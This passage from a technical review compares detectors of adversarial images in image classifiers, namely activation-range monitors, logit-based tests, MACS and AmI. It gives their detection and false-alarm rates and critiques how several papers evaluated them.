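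Another version of the monitor finds the 75 stored training images whose activations in each layer are most similar to the input's, and counts how many belong to the predicted class. The printed formula lowers the score when more of them belong to that class, which contradicts the paper's explanation and is probably a misprint. Rossolini and colleagues compared their monitors with feature squeezing, which simplifies an image, for example by smoothing it, and checks how much the network's output changes. The table shows the share of inputs that each method handled correctly, by accepting clean images and rejecting the others.

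| Inputs | MNIST, ranges | Fashion-MNIST, ranges | Fashion-MNIST, neighbours | Fashion-MNIST, feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.1% | 89.0% | 92.1% | 73.2% |
| PGD, smaller limit | 98.9% | 85.2% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| PGD, larger limit | 100% | 97.9% | 85.9% | 32.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.1% | 81.3% | 90.7% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar | 100% | 100% | 84.2% | 0% |

The unfamiliar inputs were training images altered so heavily that they no longer resembled the training data. The range-based monitor rejected all of them and detected PGD better at the larger perturbation limit. Both results make sense because the monitor looks for activations outside their usual range. Feature squeezing did best against small changes and failed against large ones.

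On Fashion-MNIST, the range monitor rejected 11% of clean images. If 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, fewer than 1 in 100 rejected inputs would be adversarial, even at the monitor's best PGD detection rate. The clean test images were relatively easy, since the network had classified all of them correctly with a confidence above 0.9. Images that the network classifies with less confidence might cause more false alarms.

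The range monitor added 22.9% to the network's running time and needed a little over 1 MB of storage, while the neighbour version added 1,188% and needed more than 3 GB.

Rossolini and colleagues also tested an attack designed to evade their monitors. Detection by the range monitor fell from 98.4% to between 74.9% and 77.9% on MNIST, depending on the attack's settings. When they reset the tolerances using examples from the same attack, detection recovered to between 92.5% and 94.9%, and false alarms rose only from 0.9% to 1.4%. Detection may not recover as well against an attacker who adapts to the new tolerances.

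The earlier findings that coverage barely correlates with robustness do not contradict these results. Those studies computed one coverage figure for a whole test set or model, whereas the monitor checks each input against the range expected for one class.

Neuron activation coverage, which Liu, Tian and colleagues published in 2024, differs from both the monitor and the neuron coverage (NC) of *DeepXplore*, despite its similar name. It estimates how densely the training data fill each part of a neuron's activation range, and treats an input as suspect if its activations fall in sparsely filled parts. It is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as pictures of objects the network never learned, so good results on that task are not evidence that it detects adversarial inputs.

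### Logit-based detectors from 2019

Softmax can hide large differences between logits, so several researchers built detectors that use the logits directly. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) set an upper limit on the top logit for each class. The limit is Q₃ + k(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of the logits from correctly classified training images. If Q₁ is 10, Q₃ is 14 and k is 3, the detector flags any image with a top logit above 26.

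With k = 3, the limit wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The paper also reports "space covered" of 26% to 89%, which it describes as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected. These figures measure how much of the range from zero to the highest adversarial logit lies above the limit, so they are not detection rates. If the limit were 50 and one adversarial image reached 500, the figure would be 90% even if every other adversarial image stayed below 50. Ozbulak and colleagues present the limit only as a first check that takes little computation, and acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it could easily avoid it.

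Other adversarial images have unusually low logits. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, found that the top logit averaged 16.5 on correctly classified MNIST images, 10.8 on BIM images and 3.4 on images from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. An upper limit on the top logit would miss most such images. Aigrain and Detyniecki trained a small network to predict from all ten logits whether the classifier's answer was correct.

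On CIFAR-10, the small network's AUC for BIM images was 97.9%, compared with 14.4% for a detector that treated low softmax confidence as suspicious. The softmax detector did poorly because the classifier was usually more confident in its errors on BIM images than in its correct answers on clean ones. For DeepFool images, softmax confidence did better, with an AUC of 95.0% compared with the small network's 89.0%. On ordinary errors, the AUC was only 69.8% with logits and 67.6% with softmax. The small network was trained on every type of bad input in the test, so these results do not show how it would handle a new attack.

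In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured how a network's logits change when random noise is added to its input. Noise tends to shift the logits of an adversarial image back towards its true class. Suppose an adversarial image of a shirt has a "coat" logit 1.0 above its "shirt" logit, and noise reduces that gap by 0.6 on average. If noise reduces the gap by an average of 0.1 for genuine coats, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the shirt's reduction is five standard deviations above that average, and the detector flags the image.

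On CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1% of PGD images with a false positive rate of 0.2%. If only 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, about a third of its alarms would be correct, a much larger share than for the monitors described above. Against an attack designed to account for the detector, detection fell to 71.4% and false positives rose to 4.5%.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticised the test for relying on "a common misconception" that peculiarities of standard attacks can reveal all adversarial examples. Detectors tested only on attacks that were not designed to evade them have often failed against attacks that were. Roth and colleagues cite a survey that classed nine of ten earlier detectors as completely broken.

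### Comparing the answer with many layers

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) presents MACS, a method that combines information from many layers of an already trained network. MACS checks whether the layers support the network's final answer in the way they usually do for that class.

For each chosen layer, MACS compresses the layer's input to a short list of numbers and groups training images with similar lists into clusters. It then records how often each class occurs in each cluster. A new image's position among a layer's clusters gives an estimated probability for every class, and MACS collects these estimates from all the chosen layers into a table. The score is the cosine similarity between this table and the average table for training images of the predicted class that the network classified correctly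 and confidently, and a low score is suspicious.

Suppose a network with two classes, "shirt" and "coat", normally gives images of coats a "coat" probability of 0.7 in an early layer and 0.9 in a late one. It might give an altered image of a shirt a "coat" probability of 0.2 in the early layer and 0.9 in the late one, so the late layer alone would not distinguish the altered shirt from a real coat. The altered shirt's score would be 0.83, compared with more than 0.99 for an ordinary coat with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.9.

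Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on two CIFAR-100 classifiers, using 13 layers of the convolutional network VGG16 and 25 layers of the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The unfamiliar images were photographs of places and house numbers. The table compares the AUC of MACS with that of plain softmax confidence.

| Inputs to detect | VGG16, MACS | VGG16, softmax | ViT-B/16, MACS | ViT-B/16, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
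| Ordinary errors | 83% | 87% | 87% | 90% |
| Unfamiliar: places | 85% | 84% | 88% | 84% |
| Unfamiliar: house numbers | 81% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| PGD | 79% | 50% | 87% | 55% |
| BIM | 78% | 51% | 85% | 56% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 90% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepFool | 93% | 96% | 95% | 93% |

MACS clearly outperforms softmax confidence only on PGD and BIM attacks, which raise confidence in the wrong class. On these attacks, softmax confidence is little better than chance at distinguishing attacked images from clean ones. The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks, as configured here, stopped just past the decision boundary, so their images had low confidence and were easy to detect from softmax confidence. Softmax confidence was also better than MACS at detecting ordinary errors.

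In practice, the method has to use one threshold for every kind of bad input. Capelli and colleagues chose a threshold that accepted 95% of the images the network classified correctly. On the vision transformer, MACS then detected 47% of PGD images (compared with 29% for softmax confidence), 70% of Carlini–Wagner images (70%), 60% of the photographs of places (51%) and 45% of ordinary errors (43%). The paper reports these results as false positive rates, by which it means the share of bad inputs that a method accepted rather than clean inputs that it rejected.

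At this threshold, feature squeezing detected all but one of the four attacks on VGG16 better than MACS did, the exception being DeepFool. Feature squeezing took 290 times as long as the network, and MACS took 2.8 times as long. Capelli and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade MACS.

### Attacks Meet Interpretability

Some detectors rely on what individual neurons appear to represent. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called AmI for the face-recognition network VGG-Face. AmI is based on the idea that the network should recognise people by features such as eyes, noses and mouths, whereas an adversarial image exploits neurons that don't represent such features.

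To find the neurons for a nose, AmI replaces the nose in one photograph with other people's noses and notes which neurons change most. It then pastes the original nose into other faces and notes which neurons change least. Neurons that appear in both groups are the nose's "witnesses". Each facial feature had fewer than 20 witnesses per layer. AmI makes a second version of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens other highly active neurons. If the two versions identify a photograph as different people, AmI flags it as adversarial.

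Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected an average of 94% of adversarial images across seven types of attack, with 100 images for each attack. It also flagged 9.91% of clean photographs, so most of its alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

The variations Tao and colleagues tested give only limited support to the explanation based on facial features. Leaving out the nose witnesses hardly changed detection but raised false alarms to 27.41%, so the witnesses may matter mainly because strengthening them preserves the right answer on clean photographs. Tao and colleagues did not report a test with randomly chosen neurons, which would have shown whether the facial features mattered.

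A 2019 reply by Carlini soon challenged the detection results, reporting a detection rate of 0% on untargeted attacks, which are meant to cause any wrong answer. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) quotes the reply. Ma and Ye then extended their re-examination in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025). They could not reproduce AmI's published results with its default settings.

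The results depended on β, a setting that controls how strongly AmI amplifies the witnesses. In the code, the multiplier is 2.15 − exp(−x/β), where x depends on the neuron's activation. If x is 8, the multiplier is 1.27 at the default β of 60 and 1.78 at a β of 8.

| Attack | Published detection | Detection at β = 60 | β that matched the published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
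| Patch, next target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Matching the published figures took five different settings, but a defender has to choose one without knowing which attack will come.

Ma and Ye also tested AmI with β lowered to 5 on three Carlini–Wagner images that it had missed at the default setting, and report that it detected all three. Lowering β also had drawbacks, which appeared in their larger runs.

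| Outcome on Carlini–Wagner images | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Network right, not flagged | 4,241 | 437 |
| Network right, flagged | 10 | 4,948 |
| Network wrong, not flagged | 3 | 0 |
| Network wrong, flagged | 10 | 1,320 |

At a β of 5, AmI flagged every image that had fooled the network, but it also flagged 92% of those that had not, which are false positives under Ma and Ye's definitions. At the default setting, AmI flagged 10 of the 13 images that fooled the network and 0.2% of the rest.

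Ma and Ye also found that results changed with the operating system and the software library, although they checked this on at most four adversarial images per system. Tao and colleagues did measure false alarms on clean photographs, so Ma and Ye are mistaken in criticizing the original evaluation for using only adversarial images. They did not repeat the false-alarm measurement at the lower values of β, so it is unclear whether any single setting can achieve both the published detection and false-alarm rates.
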